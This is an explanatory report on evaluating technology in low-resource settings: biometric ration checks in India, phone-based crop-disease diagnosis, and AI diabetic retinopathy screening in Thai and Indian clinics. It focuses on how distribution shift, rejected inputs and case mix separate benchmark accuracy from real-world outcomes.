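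Real failures will include both network outages that affect a whole village for a day and worn thumbs that affect one person for years. An evaluator can't tell these apart by counting transactions, and has to follow the same households for several months and count how many miss two or more rations in a row.

### The Jharkhand experiment

For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) worked with the government of Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, to randomize the order in which subdistricts got the machines. The study covered 132 subdistricts with about 15 million beneficiaries. A lottery chose 87 subdistricts to start in the second half of 2016, and the other 45 waited until the middle of 2017. The economists measured leakage as the difference between the grain sent to shops, according to government records, and the grain households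 told surveyors they had received.

In this first phase, the fingerprint requirement did not reduce leakage. The average household received about as much grain as before, but the cost of collecting it, in time and money, rose by roughly 17%, partly because more trips to the shop failed. The burden fell mainly on the roughly 23% of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their card before the rollout. The value of what they received fell by about 10%, and more of them got nothing.

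The way dealers steal helps explain why the fingerprint checks had no effect on leakage. A check stops a dealer from inventing customers, but it doesn't stop him from giving a real customer 18 kg and recording 20, because the machine confirms the customer's identity and not the amount handed over. Officials had aimed the technology at identity fraud, but much of the theft in Jharkhand seems to have come from giving real customers less than was recorded.

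The second phase, called reconciliation, began in July 2017. Until then, the state had sent each shop its full allocation every month, regardless of the sales its machine had recorded. From then on, the state subtracted the grain that the shop should still have had in stock. If a dealer had received 1,000 kg and recorded sales of 700 kg, the next delivery would be 300 kg smaller.

Leakage then fell substantially, but households also received less. Between about a fifth and a third of the cut in government supplies came out of rations, and the rest was a reduction in leakage. Shops that had used the machines longest had the largest recorded stocks, which included grain their dealers had sold off months earlier. These dealers had less to hand out, so their customers received smaller rations because of thefts that had already taken place. After a few months of complaints, the state suspended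 the scheme.

Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the two phases. They attribute much of the harm to how officials managed the change. For example, the state could have forgiven the old stock balances before it began making deductions, and linked more cards before it required a fingerprint.

Researchers disagreed about how to describe these results. Drèze et al., who had studied the ration system for years, objected on the website Ideas for India that summaries of the study gave the impression that it provides experimental evidence of a fall in leakage, "when it does nothing of the sort". They are right about the experiment, because the lottery tested only the fingerprint requirement, which did not reduce leakage. Reconciliation began in all the shops at the same time, so the economists had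 to judge it by comparing the months before and after. That comparison is weaker evidence than a lottery but still fairly convincing, since supplies dropped sharply as soon as the rule changed. Muralidharan and colleagues defended their interpretation.

### The government's case and the fallbacks

The government argues that biometric checks keep benefits for the people entitled to them. In July 2026 its Press Information Bureau, or PIB, described Aadhaar verification in nutrition programs as a way to prevent leakage and eliminate "ghost entries", names on the list that belong to no real person. Online checks also let migrant workers draw rations far from home, because any connected shop can confirm who a customer is. This was very difficult with a paper card tied to one dealer.

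The checks have not eliminated ghost beneficiaries. The New Indian Express' *2.4K ‘dead’ workers use Aadhaar to get PDS benefits in Odisha* (2026) reports an audit that found 2,487 cases of rations going to construction workers who had died. One living member's fingerprint can release a whole household's ration, so the check alone cannot remove dead members from the card.

Nobody had tested what would happen to genuine people who failed the fingerprint check. Ramanathan recounts that in 2011 the Planning Commission told a parliamentary committee that there would be failures and that the agencies using Aadhaar would have to work out their own procedures for them. In September 2017 an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in Jharkhand. Her family had gone without rations for months after officials cancelled a card that was not linked to Aadhaar. The family said she died of hunger, while the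 government blamed malaria. The next month the central food ministry issued firmer rules, telling states not to refuse food to anyone because of a missing Aadhaar number or a failed fingerprint check, and to have dealers record such sales in an exceptions register.

Any test has to include a rule of that kind, because people go hungry when both the fingerprint check and the fallback fail them. If 5% of people fail the fingerprint check and the fallback works for nine in ten of them, 0.5% go without food. If it works for only four in ten, 3% go without, which is six times as many with the same fingerprint reader.

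The fallbacks tend to fail the same people as the fingerprint check. A one-time password sent by text needs a phone number registered with Aadhaar, which an elderly widow may not have. An exceptions register helps only if the dealer is willing to use it, and the dealer may worry about being accused of fraud.

In theory, irises are a better alternative to fingerprints. UIDAI measured an accuracy above 99.2% in a 2012 trial with 5,833 residents of Mysore district. In simulations by Sadhwani and colleagues, choosing the best fingers or irises for each person cut false rejections by several orders of magnitude. Their method would have required iris scans from only 32% to 41% of residents, but every shop would have needed an iris camera.

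Shops are still adding these alternatives more than a decade later. In June, Punjabi Jagran (2026) reported that all 471 ration depots in one district had begun scanning irises, mainly for older people and labourers whose fingerprints would not scan. Anyone who had had a lens put in an eye since enrolling would first have to update their Aadhaar record. Cataract surgery is most common among older people, so the scanners would reject some of the people they were meant to help. In October, Jagran (2026) reported that older cardholders in Kushinagar district, Uttar Pradesh, could use a one-time password if both their fingerprint and iris scans failed.

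### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

India's largest recent test of a biometric other than fingerprints has been in nutrition rather than ration shops. Village childcare centres called anganwadis give "take-home rations" to pregnant women, new mothers and young children. According to News Nation's *Face capturing, e-KYC completed for 75.12 per cent of eligible beneficiaries*, face recognition for these rations was piloted in August 2024, introduced as an option across the country in December 2024 and made mandatory in July 2025. A worker registers each beneficiary once, with an Aadhaar check and a live photograph, and then matches the face at each month's collection. The matching can run offline, which removes one of the old causes of failure.

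Registration went quickly. Millennium Post's *Face recognition, e-KYC completed for 75% of 'Take Home Ration' beneficiaries* reports that about 75% of 49.1 million beneficiaries had registered by 5 August 2025. Kashmir Life's *Over 3,100 Anganwadi Centres in Jammu Kashmir Using Offline Poshan Tracker Mode* gives 97.65% of 48.1 million, from a government reply in July 2026, which leaves about 1.1 million people unregistered. The total also fell by a million. Children who grew too old for the program may account for the drop, but removing unregistered names from the list would also raise the percentage.

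Neither figure is a failure rate, because registering someone once does not show that the monthly match works. Deccan Herald's *2.79 crore anganwadi kids avail benefits of Take-Home Ration scheme* (2026) comes closest to measuring use. It reports that by December 2025 about 91% of the children had registered, but only a little over half had received rations through the system. The ministry's counts do not quite agree with its percentages. The gap between registration and receipt need not mean that matching failed, since some centres may have handed out food without the scan or had no food to hand out. The published numbers are not enough to determine the cause. South First reports that when members of parliament asked about the scheme in 2026, the ministry gave no data on how many people had had their nutrition delayed or denied because the app, the face match or the identity check failed.

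Ration shops are now getting the same technology. On 29 September 2026, UIDAI and the food department announced face authentication as an extra option for customers whose fingerprints are hard to read (Business Standard, *UIDAI announces 5 initiatives to make Aadhaar services more accessible*, 2026). Each state decides whether to add it to its own system, so for now a bricklayer with worn fingertips may be able to use it in one state but not in another.

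## Diagnosing crop disease from phone photographs

A farmer who gets a wrong diagnosis from a phone app may not find out until harvest, after spraying for the wrong problem or pulling up healthy plants, whereas a customer at a ration shop knows at once when a fingerprint check has failed. Developers began building diagnostic apps about ten years ago, hoping to reach farmers who rarely see an agricultural adviser but own a phone with a camera. Much of the research comes from PlantVillage, a group at Penn State University, and its partners in Switzerland and Tanzania. They tested a series of related systems on their own photographs, on other people's, and in fields, which makes it fairly easy to see where accuracy fell.

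### The PlantVillage photographs

PlantVillage is also the name of the group's public collection of about 54,300 leaf photographs from 14 crops, sorted into 38 classes such as "tomato, late blight" or "soybean, healthy". The photographers picked leaves off the plants, laid each one on a grey or black sheet, and photographed it outdoors with a single digital camera. According to *Lightweight frequency-aware hybrid vision transformer for fine-grained plant disease recognition*, they often took several pictures of one leaf while rotating it, and the diseased leaves they chose generally had obvious symptoms.

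In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) trained neural networks on part of this collection and tested them on the rest. The best network named both the crop and the disease correctly in 99.35% of the test images, compared with 2.6% for random guessing.

The researchers also gathered two small sets of photographs from other sources, such as agricultural advisory services. Accuracy fell to 31.4% on the first set and 31.7% on the second. The first set had only 121 images, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 40%. Both figures are also slightly flattering because they come from whichever network did best on each set. A farmer would know which crop was in the picture. With that information, and counting only crops with two or more classes, accuracy on the first set was 48%, compared with 23% for guessing.

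The April 2016 preprint by Mohanty and colleagues gave both the 99.35% and the 31.4% in its abstract. The journal version's abstract, published that September, kept only the 99.35%.

### Why a random split hides the loss

Researchers often shuffle one collection of labelled photographs and hold back a fifth of it to test a model. The score on that fifth is a good estimate of how often the model will correctly label new photographs taken under the same conditions, which include the camera, the field, the weather and the photographer's habits. Farmers take photographs under different conditions, so the score does not measure the model's accuracy on theirs. Adding more photographs taken under the original conditions only makes the estimate for those conditions more precise.

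If a photographer takes every picture of early blight on sunny mornings and every picture of late blight on cloudy afternoons, a model that uses only brightness to tell them apart will score 100% on both the training and held-out photographs. On a farm where the two blights are equally common and the weather is unrelated to which one a plant has, the model will be right half the time.

Mohanty and colleagues checked for overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples instead of learning a general rule. A network they trained on only 20% of the images scored 98.2% on the other 80%. This is good evidence that the network had not memorised individual photographs, but it could still have learned patterns in how the photographs were taken that were common across the whole collection.

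A careless split between training and test images adds another problem, because pictures of the same leaf can end up in both sets. Mohanty and colleagues could link 41,112 of the images to particular leaves, and they kept all the pictures of each of those leaves in the same set. The developers of *GreenAid*, a more recent diagnostic system, used a version of PlantVillage enlarged with altered copies to about 87,000 images, and split it at random image by image. They concede that pictures of the same plant may be in both sets and that their score may therefore be an upper bound.

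Distribution shift can change how common each condition is, as well as how the pictures look. Benabbas, Brahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis*, trained models on PlantVillage's potato leaves, of which 7% were healthy. They tested the models on 945 photographs from elsewhere, including 224 that came through a farmers' app, and 59% of those showed healthy leaves. A model trained on so few healthy leaves is likely to report disease too often on such photographs. The list of possible answers may also leave out a farmer's crop. PlantVillage contains no rice, so a model with only its 38 answers will give a rice farmer a diagnosis for some other crop.

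### What eight background pixels gave away

In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) reduced every PlantVillage photograph to eight pixels, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides. These pixels show the sheet behind the leaf and contain nothing about disease. A simple classifier trained on them still identified the correct class out of 38 in 49.0% of cases. As a check, Noyan repeated the test on a standard set of handwritten digits, and the classifier scored 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

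The 2.6% chance rate assumes classes of equal size. PlantVillage's classes vary in size, so the fair baseline is somewhat higher, but this cannot plausibly account for 49% accuracy. The classifier must have been learning how the photographers took each batch of pictures, which Noyan calls capture bias. If they photographed most of one disease in one session, the classifier could identify that disease from the shade of the sheet and the light that day.

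The experiment shows that the shortcut was available, but not that the networks of 2016 used it. Mohanty and colleagues had worried about this and retrained their networks on images with the background removed. Accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point, but this doesn't rule out the shortcut, because light and focus affect the leaf as well as the sheet behind it. Noyan found that a single measure of blur predicted the class about equally well from the leaf alone (10.0%) and from the whole picture (11.7%). Unequal class sizes could explain a good part of scores this low, so they are weaker evidence than the eight-pixel result.

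*Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0* (2026) proposes routinely testing a model on the original pictures, the leaves alone and the backgrounds alone. A high score on the backgrounds is a clear warning of background bias, but even if that score is low, there may still be capture bias in the leaves.

Adding photographs from farms can make matters worse. Noyan describes an enlarged version of PlantVillage with 58 classes, of which 31% contained only field photographs and 48% only laboratory ones. A model could rule out many wrong answers by telling the two settings apart. Noyan advises collecting a separate test set that matches the intended use and reporting the score on that.

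### Cassava leaves in Tanzania

Cassava, a starchy root, is a major source of calories for about two in five Africans. Two viral diseases do the most damage to it. Cassava mosaic disease mottles and often twists the leaves. Cassava brown streak disease can ruin the roots, but its leaf symptoms are faint. Green mites are a third common problem.

For *Deep Learning for Image-Based Cassava Disease Detection*, Ramcharan, Baranowski and colleagues (2017) spent four weeks photographing leaves on living plants, rather than on plain sheets, in experimental fields near Bagamoyo, Tanzania. The backgrounds included soil, hands and shoes. Their best model scored 93% on held-out images. Those images showed real field conditions, but they came from the same fields, weeks and type of camera as the training images.

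*A Mobile-Based Deep Learning Model for Cassava Disease Diagnosis* (Ramcharan, McCloskey and colleagues, 2019) describes the same group's test of a later model on a phone. They trained it on 2,415 images with the clearest symptoms, to see whether it would also recognise milder ones. An expert chose 120 leaves in a Tanzanian field, 40 for each of the three problems, half with mild symptoms and half with pronounced ones. The researchers made the leaves easier to diagnose by wiping them, shading them with an umbrella in bright sun, and holding the phone parallel to them.

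| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images, pronounced symptoms | 94% | 68% | 0.79 |
| Field photographs, pronounced symptoms | 92% | 39% | 0.54 |
| Field photographs, mild symptoms | 75% | 17% | 0.26 |

When the app named a disease in a leaf with pronounced symptoms, it was usually right. Its main failing was missing most of the diseased leaflets. It correctly identified only 4% of leaflets with mild mosaic disease, probably because the model had learned to rely on the twisted leaf shape that appears later in the disease.

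### How the mix of cases changes the score

The same study reports accuracy separately, at 80.6% for pronounced symptoms and 43.2% for mild ones. These figures are hard to reconcile with the recall unless they leave out leaflets for which the app gave no diagnosis, but they are useful for an example. If p is the share of cases with pronounced symptoms, then:

overall accuracy = 80.6% × p + 43.2% × (1 − p)

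In the study, half of the leaves had pronounced symptoms, which gives an overall accuracy of 61.9%. Suppose one team tests the app late in the season, when 90% of diseased plants have pronounced symptoms, and another tests it early, when only 20% do. The first team will report an accuracy of 76.9% and the second 50.7%. Their results differ by 26 percentage points even though the app, the phone and the diseases are the same.

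Suppose the developers improve the app by five points on both kinds of case and test the new version early in the season. It will score 55.7% and seem much worse than the old version did in the late-season test. Reporting results for mild and pronounced cases separately avoids this, because anyone can then recalculate the total for the mix on their own farms. Mild cases also matter out of proportion to their number, because farmers control both virus diseases partly by removing infected plants early.

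### Nuru against extension officers and farmers

The cassava work led to Nuru, a free app that works offline on Android phones. Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, compared it with the people a farmer might otherwise rely on. They showed 170 images of cassava leaves, for 15 seconds each, to 60 people: researchers, farmers, and extension officers, who advise farmers on behalf of the government. Half of each group had been trained in cassava diseases.

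| Average score | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 86% | 21% |
| Extension officers | 49% | 32% |
| Farmers | 23% | 12% |

On the same images, the 2018 version of Nuru averaged 40%, ranging from 30% to 54% depending on the phone. The 2020 version averaged 65%, which was 16 points better than the trained extension officers and 42 points better than the trained farmers. Few farmers can ask a cassava researcher, so these comparisons matter most for deciding whether to offer the app. A reviewer who compared the 65% only with the first cassava model's 93% and the 99% on PlantVillage might well have called Nuru a failure.

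The margin is less certain than it looks, because a different mix of diseases could have changed it considerably. Brown streak disease accounted for 69 of the 170 images, so answering "brown streak" every time would have scored 41%, more than the untrained officers and both groups of farmers. In addition, farmers normally look at a whole plant they have watched grow, not at a leaf on a screen for 15 seconds.

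The reference standard was the agreed opinion of ten experts at the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture, whose staff had also labelled Nuru's training images. When two of the institute's experts examined 75 plants, their diagnoses of mosaic disease matched laboratory virus tests in 95% of plants, and their diagnoses of brown streak matched in 81%. They missed 9 of the 44 plants infected with brown streak viruses, mostly because those plants had few or no symptoms, and an app trained on leaf photographs will miss such plants too.

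The study measured diagnoses, not harvests. A farmer with a correct diagnosis still needs healthy planting material or another affordable remedy, the last condition in the chain described earlier.

### What the fixes gained

Inspecting more leaves produced the largest measured gain. Mrisho and colleagues tested the Nuru app on 50 plants in the field. From single leaves, it identified mosaic disease 59% of the time, mite damage 56% and brown streak only 21%, partly because symptoms are spread unevenly over a plant. Mite damage appears mostly on the upper leaves and brown streak on the lower ones. When the researchers used three upper and three lower leaves, Nuru identified mosaic disease and mite damage in 93% of affected plants and brown streak in 73%. The developers later built the six-leaf method into the app.

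Checking more leaves also raises the chance of a false alarm, which may lead a farmer to pull up a healthy plant. Nuru correctly cleared 90% of leaves from healthy plants. If one flagged leaf is enough to diagnose a plant as diseased, and errors on different leaves are independent, a healthy plant has only a 53% chance (0.9^6) of passing all six checks. Errors on the same plant are probably related, which would make false alarms less frequent, and the app may combine the leaf results more cautiously. The field test included only five healthy plants, too few to show how often healthy plants are misdiagnosed.

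Updating the software also helped. The researchers used mostly newer phones in 2020, which could explain some of the improvement since 2018, but the score for the Tecno Camon CM, which they tested in both years, doubled from 34% to 68%.

It is harder to tell how much field photographs contributed, because the studies also changed the crop and the model. Field images don't guarantee a realistic test. *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and colleagues, 2026) reports about 99% on held-out images that a robot took during two field campaigns. On PlantDoc, a more varied public collection, the system scored 64% to 69%. The tasks differ, but one robot in one set of fields can produce photographs almost as uniform as PlantVillage's.

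Nuru also guides users to point the camera at an unhealthy-looking leaf and get it in focus before starting. Mrisho and colleagues did not measure the effect of this guidance separately, but they tested whether using the app taught people to recognise diseases themselves. A training course raised extension officers' average score from 35% to 50%, and the score stayed at about 50% after two weeks of using Nuru.

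### General vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Nuru can recognise only the crop problems it was trained to find. A farmer can now send a photograph to a general vision-language model, which answers written questions about images. *Are vision-language models ready to zero-shot replace supervised classification models in agriculture?* (Ranario and Earles, 2025) tested several of these models on 26 sets of farm images. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 62% when it could choose from a list of answers. When it had to name the problem without a list, it scored 30%, even with a second model giving credit for synonyms. Always naming the most common class in each set would have scored 33%.

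Specialist classifiers, one for each image set, averaged 98%. However, Ranario and Earles trained and tested them on random splits of the same sets, as happened with PlantVillage, so the specialists' lead is probably exaggerated. *BananaVLM* (2026), a study of banana diseases, gives a fairer comparison because it also used images from outside the training set. A small model trained on about 800 labelled images scored 92% on familiar images and 83% on unfamiliar ones, while the best Gemini models tested scored 42% and 24%.

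The largest study so far uses pictures that farmers took for their own purposes. In *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis*, Ganesh, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.16 million photographs sent to FarmerChat, a chat service that gives farming advice. Nearly all came from Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Many were dark or blurred, and some showed a hand or a farm animal. An automatic quality check rejected 46.8% of the images it assessed. Blurred photographs similarly delay eye screening in clinics. The system named even the crop in only 52% of all the photographs sent in.

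The check rejected 45% of the photographs from India and 18% of those from Kenya. Ganesh and colleagues have not yet measured how many of the rejected photographs were usable, so some of the rejections may have been mistakes. The check used GPT-4o, which sometimes produced different results for the same image.

In a comparison of several systems on 7,636 of the photographs, GPT-5.4 named the problem correctly in 40%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 39%, and a specialist model trained on FarmerChat pictures in 73%. The two general models had similar scores but differed in how often they gave a diagnosis. GPT-5.4 gave none for 42% of the photographs, which counted as errors, and was right about 70% of the time when it did answer. Gemini answered far more often, but only 46% of its answers were right. A farmer who can ask someone else when the model gives no diagnosis may be better off with GPT-5.4.

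The correct answers came from a vote among five AI models, including GPT-5.4, so none of these scores measures agreement with a plant expert. The specialist model learned mainly from the same panel's labels, which gave it an advantage. Newer general models have since come out and may do better.

Another system can ask the farmer for a more useful picture, such as a close-up of the centre of a maize plant, where caterpillars hide. It asked for a second photograph in 57.5% of cases, including many where it had already identified both the crop and the problem correctly. The system was not yet answering live queries when Ganesh and colleagues wrote, so they could not say how many farmers would send the second picture.

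## Eye-disease screening in Thailand and India

A farmer can easily retake a blurred photograph of a plant, but in some Thai clinics, a patient whose eye photograph was too dark had to travel to a different clinic on another day. Nurses took the photographs to check for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage from diabetes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The vessels leak or become blocked, and in the most advanced stage, called proliferative, fragile new ones grow. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician estimates that about 30% of people with diabetes have some retinopathy. Laser treatment or injections can save much of their sight, but many people notice nothing until the damage is advanced, so health services try to photograph everyone with diabetes regularly.

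Thailand had too few people to read the photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports that the country had 1,500 ophthalmologists, half of them in Bangkok, for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. In 2013 the health ministry set out to screen at least 60% of diabetic patients, but it had not reached 50% in any year since. Google offered software that could read a photograph while the patient was still in the clinic.

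### How the software grades a photograph

Google's classifier combines ten neural networks trained on retinal photographs with known grades. A nurse or technician photographs the retina, and each network receives the picture at 779 by 779 pixels. The network returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of five grades (no retinopathy, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative), indicating its confidence in that grade. It returns another number for macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that can damage sight at any grade. The software combines the ten networks' scores and compares them with preset thresholds to assign a single grade. Patients with moderate disease or worse, or with macular edema, should see an ophthalmologist.

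The network also gives each photograph a gradability score. If the score is below a threshold set by the developers, perhaps because the picture is blurred or dark, the software gives no grade. A lax threshold gives nearly everybody a result, including people whose retina is barely visible. A stricter one leaves more patients without a result, but the software makes few mistakes on the clear pictures that remain. Google chose a fairly strict threshold to protect the accuracy of the grades.

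### 25,326 gradable photographs

Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested the software on archived photographs from Thailand's screening program, taken from 7,517 patients across all 13 health regions. They compared it with the 13 ophthalmologists, nurses and technicians who graded photographs for those regions. On 25,326 gradable images, the software's sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy was 97%, against 74% for the human graders, and its specificity was 96%, against 98%. Sensitivity among the regional graders ranged from 41% to 91%.

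These scores are somewhat generous because, where the software and the grader agreed, the researchers mostly took the shared answer as correct. When they adjusted for this, the software's sensitivity fell to 86% and the graders' to 61%.

The researchers started with 29,943 images and excluded 4,595 of them, about 15%, because the software, the regional grader or both had judged them unreadable. They acknowledged that this may have inflated the software's accuracy. Excluding images that were not "gradable" did not affect patients, because the photographs were old and nobody was waiting for a result. It matters more in a clinic, where patients are waiting.

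A screening program has to decide what to do with those patients, and an accuracy score for gradable images doesn't show the effect of that decision. Suppose the software rejects 15% of photographs, equally often for sick and healthy people, and matches the headline result on the rest. If the clinic sends people with rejected photographs home, it catches 82% of cases instead of 97%. If it refers them all to a specialist, it catches slightly over 97%, but the share of healthy people it correctly clears drops from 96% to 82%.

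The software's standard for a readable photograph was reasonable. When the software and a regional grader disagreed about whether a photograph was good enough to grade for retinopathy, a panel of retina specialists agreed with the software 71% of the time.

### What the nurses dealt with

Emma Beede, a researcher at Google, and her colleagues studied how nurses used the system in 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. They visited regularly over eight months, watching eye screenings and interviewing the nurses. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a conflict between the image quality the model required and the quality that clinics with limited resources could produce.

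MIT Technology Review's account of the study, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. They told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses believed the rejected photographs showed no disease and the trip was unnecessary. They lost time retaking pictures or trying to edit them until the software accepted them.

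The software ran on remote servers, so clinics had to upload every photograph over their internet connection. The system could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes, but one nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only 10 people in two hours.

The old arrangement had been slow too, because nurses sent the photographs to a specialist elsewhere and could wait up to 10 weeks for an answer. When the new system worked, a nurse could tell a patient the result on the spot and refer anyone who needed it. Beede said one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with the tool. Under Toyama's amplification thesis, a nurse like her would gain the most, though she is only one example.

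The researchers also changed the procedure during the study. Beede explains in a post on Google's blog, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), that eye specialists began reviewing ungradable photographs alongside the patient's medical records, in place of an automatic referral. This spared some patients a trip without any change to the model.

### Accuracy held up in Thai clinics

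The prospective study, which followed patients as they came in for screening, ran from December 2018 to March 2020. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The software graded each patient's photographs during the visit. As a precaution, a regional retina specialist also read every image, and a separate panel of specialists determined the correct grades.

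For sight-threatening disease, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The regional specialists had a sensitivity of 84.8% and almost the same specificity. The national program's usual graders are not retina specialists, so the software may well outperform normal practice by a wider margin. The software succeeded in working clinics, with results fairly close to those of the retrospective study.

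The accuracy result is compatible with what the nurses reported. Beede's team did its fieldwork alongside a study of the system's performance in the clinics, almost certainly this one. An accuracy score measures how often the software's reading agrees with the panel's, so a slow connection or a long queue doesn't affect it. Suppose a clinic photographs 100 patients, and the software rejects the photographs of 20 and grades 76 of the other 80 correctly. Its accuracy on graded patients is 95%, but only 76 of the 100 people go home with a correct result.

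The rejection problem persisted in the prospective study. Retinal Physician's review reports that the system rejected between 8% and 39% of images, presumably varying by site. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, for suspected disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. Some of those referred for ungradable images or poor eyesight will have needed an eye doctor for another reason, such as a cataract.

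The researchers had also excluded people with known severe retinopathy, earlier laser treatment or other eye diseases that needed a specialist, and anyone whose eyes the nurse could not photograph at all. Most of these people already need a specialist, so excluding them is sensible, but it also removes some of the patients who are hardest to photograph or grade.

In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), a commentary on the study, Yuan and Lee objected that the study had not tested one supposed advantage of instant results, that more patients will act on them. They also warned that a patient who accepted a referral might find no specialist care available.

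### An audit after 600,000 patients

In the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu, the software moved beyond trials. Aravind Eye Hospitals began working with Google and its sister company Verily in 2018, and the system, known there as ARDA, has since screened more than 600,000 patients. Software that works well at launch can perform worse later if staff change how they take photographs, cameras go out of adjustment, the mix of patients changes, or an update introduces new errors.

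*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this had happened, using photographs drawn at random about once every three months from January 2019 to July 2023. The audit covers 4,537 patients from 45 sites, slightly under 1% of those screened. Three US ophthalmologists graded each photograph, and the audit kept only those on which all three reached agreement, which may have removed some difficult images.

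Random selection matters because a hospital cannot learn about missed cases from the patients its software refers. If ophthalmologists examine everyone the software flags, they can count the false alarms. But the people it wrongly cleared have gone home and may not return until their sight gets worse. A random sample of patients includes some of these missed cases.

The ophthalmologists could grade 3,941 of the photographs for retinopathy, and 146 of these showed severe or proliferative disease. On the gradable photographs, ARDA detected severe or proliferative disease with a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. It graded four of these cases as only moderate, but the program also refers moderate cases, so every severe or proliferative case would have been referred.

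This is reassuring, because about half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years. But even with no missed referrals among 146 cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 2%. A sample of 500 patients would have contained only about 16 severe cases, too few to show whether the software was missing one in ten. Google, Verily and Aravind audited their own system, and they recommend that other companies publish similar results despite the cost.

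The sites differed in how much they relied on the software. At the large hospitals, an ophthalmologist examined every patient, and at the smaller vision centres, an ophthalmologist reviewed every case remotely. At the diabetes clinics, patients had only a photograph and ARDA's grade, so a missed case was least likely to be noticed there.

### Why half of the severe flags were wrong

When ARDA graded a patient as having severe or proliferative disease, it was right 50.7% of the time. This share, called the positive predictive value, is low because the disease is uncommon, as in the earlier example of screening 1,000 people. Only 3.7% of the patients with gradable photographs had retinopathy that advanced.

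Consider 10,000 such patients. About 370 have severe or proliferative disease, and with a sensitivity of 97.0% the software flags 359 of them. The other 9,630 do not, but with a specificity of 96.4% it wrongly flags 3.6% of these, or about 347 people. In symbols:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

= (0.970 × 0.037) / (0.970 × 0.037 + 0.036 × 0.963) ≈ 0.51

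The small difference from the reported 50.7% comes from rounding.

Brant and colleagues also calculated results for sight-threatening disease, a broader category that adds macular edema.

| Category | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or proliferative retinopathy | 3.7% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 50.7% |
| Sight-threatening disease | 10.1% | 95.9% | 94.9% | 67.9% |

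The software produced more false positives and more false negatives on the broader category, but its positive results were more often right because the condition was nearly three times as common. A buyer who compared two products by predictive values measured in different clinics could easily choose the worse one.

The false alarms were probably less serious than they sound. Some of the patients ARDA wrongly graded as severe likely had moderate disease, which requires a referral anyway.

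Rejected photographs led to additional referrals. ARDA classified 947 of the 4,537 images (20.9%) as ungradable for retinopathy, compared with 596 (13.1%) for the ophthalmologists. ARDA's rate was 32.5% for people over 60 and 14.9% for younger patients. Staff could take up to three photographs of each eye and then use drops to widen the pupils, so the share of patients who ended up without a grade may have been lower.

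At least 1,621 of the 4,537 patients (36%) would need referral under the program's rules, based on the sampled images alone. These are the 947 with ungradable images and the 674 whom ARDA graded as moderate or worse. Some others would qualify because of macular edema. On this rough count, about half of the referrals would be for photographs the software could not read. Brant and colleagues note that each hospital could adjust the threshold to suit its resources.

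### Photographs taken at the door

Aravind specialises in eye care, and its staff used fixed cameras at its sites. In much of India, though, screening depends on field workers with little training who photograph people at home with a handheld camera and without drops to widen the pupils. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues (2022) tested a commercial Zeiss product on photographs of 20,489 eyes from such visits in 20 parts of the country. The product's developers had trained it on pictures taken through widened pupils, so the test involved a distribution shift like that in the crop photographs.

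The software correctly identified 63% of the eyes with moderate or worse retinopathy, and only 30% of the eyes it placed in that category belonged there. Results varied widely between sites, and at some of them over 30% of the eyes had no gradable photograph. The comparison put the software at a disadvantage because it analyzed only one view of the retina, while the human graders used every picture of the eye. The graders also found the photographs difficult, and two graders looking at the same eye agreed only moderately well.

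Training a model on pictures like those it will be used on helps considerably. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a model trained on photographs that field workers took with handheld cameras at 20 Indian sites. The model reached a sensitivity of about 94% and a specificity of 96%, but the researchers tested it on pictures from the same sites, so its accuracy in a new district may be lower.

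### Choosing a product in Punjab

Health officials can choose from many screening software products, but official approval does not ensure that they perform equally well. Retinal Physician's review describes a comparison of eight products approved for sale in Europe, using about 200,000 routine screenings in London. Among people with no visible retinopathy, false-alarm rates ranged from 4.3% to 61.4% across the products.

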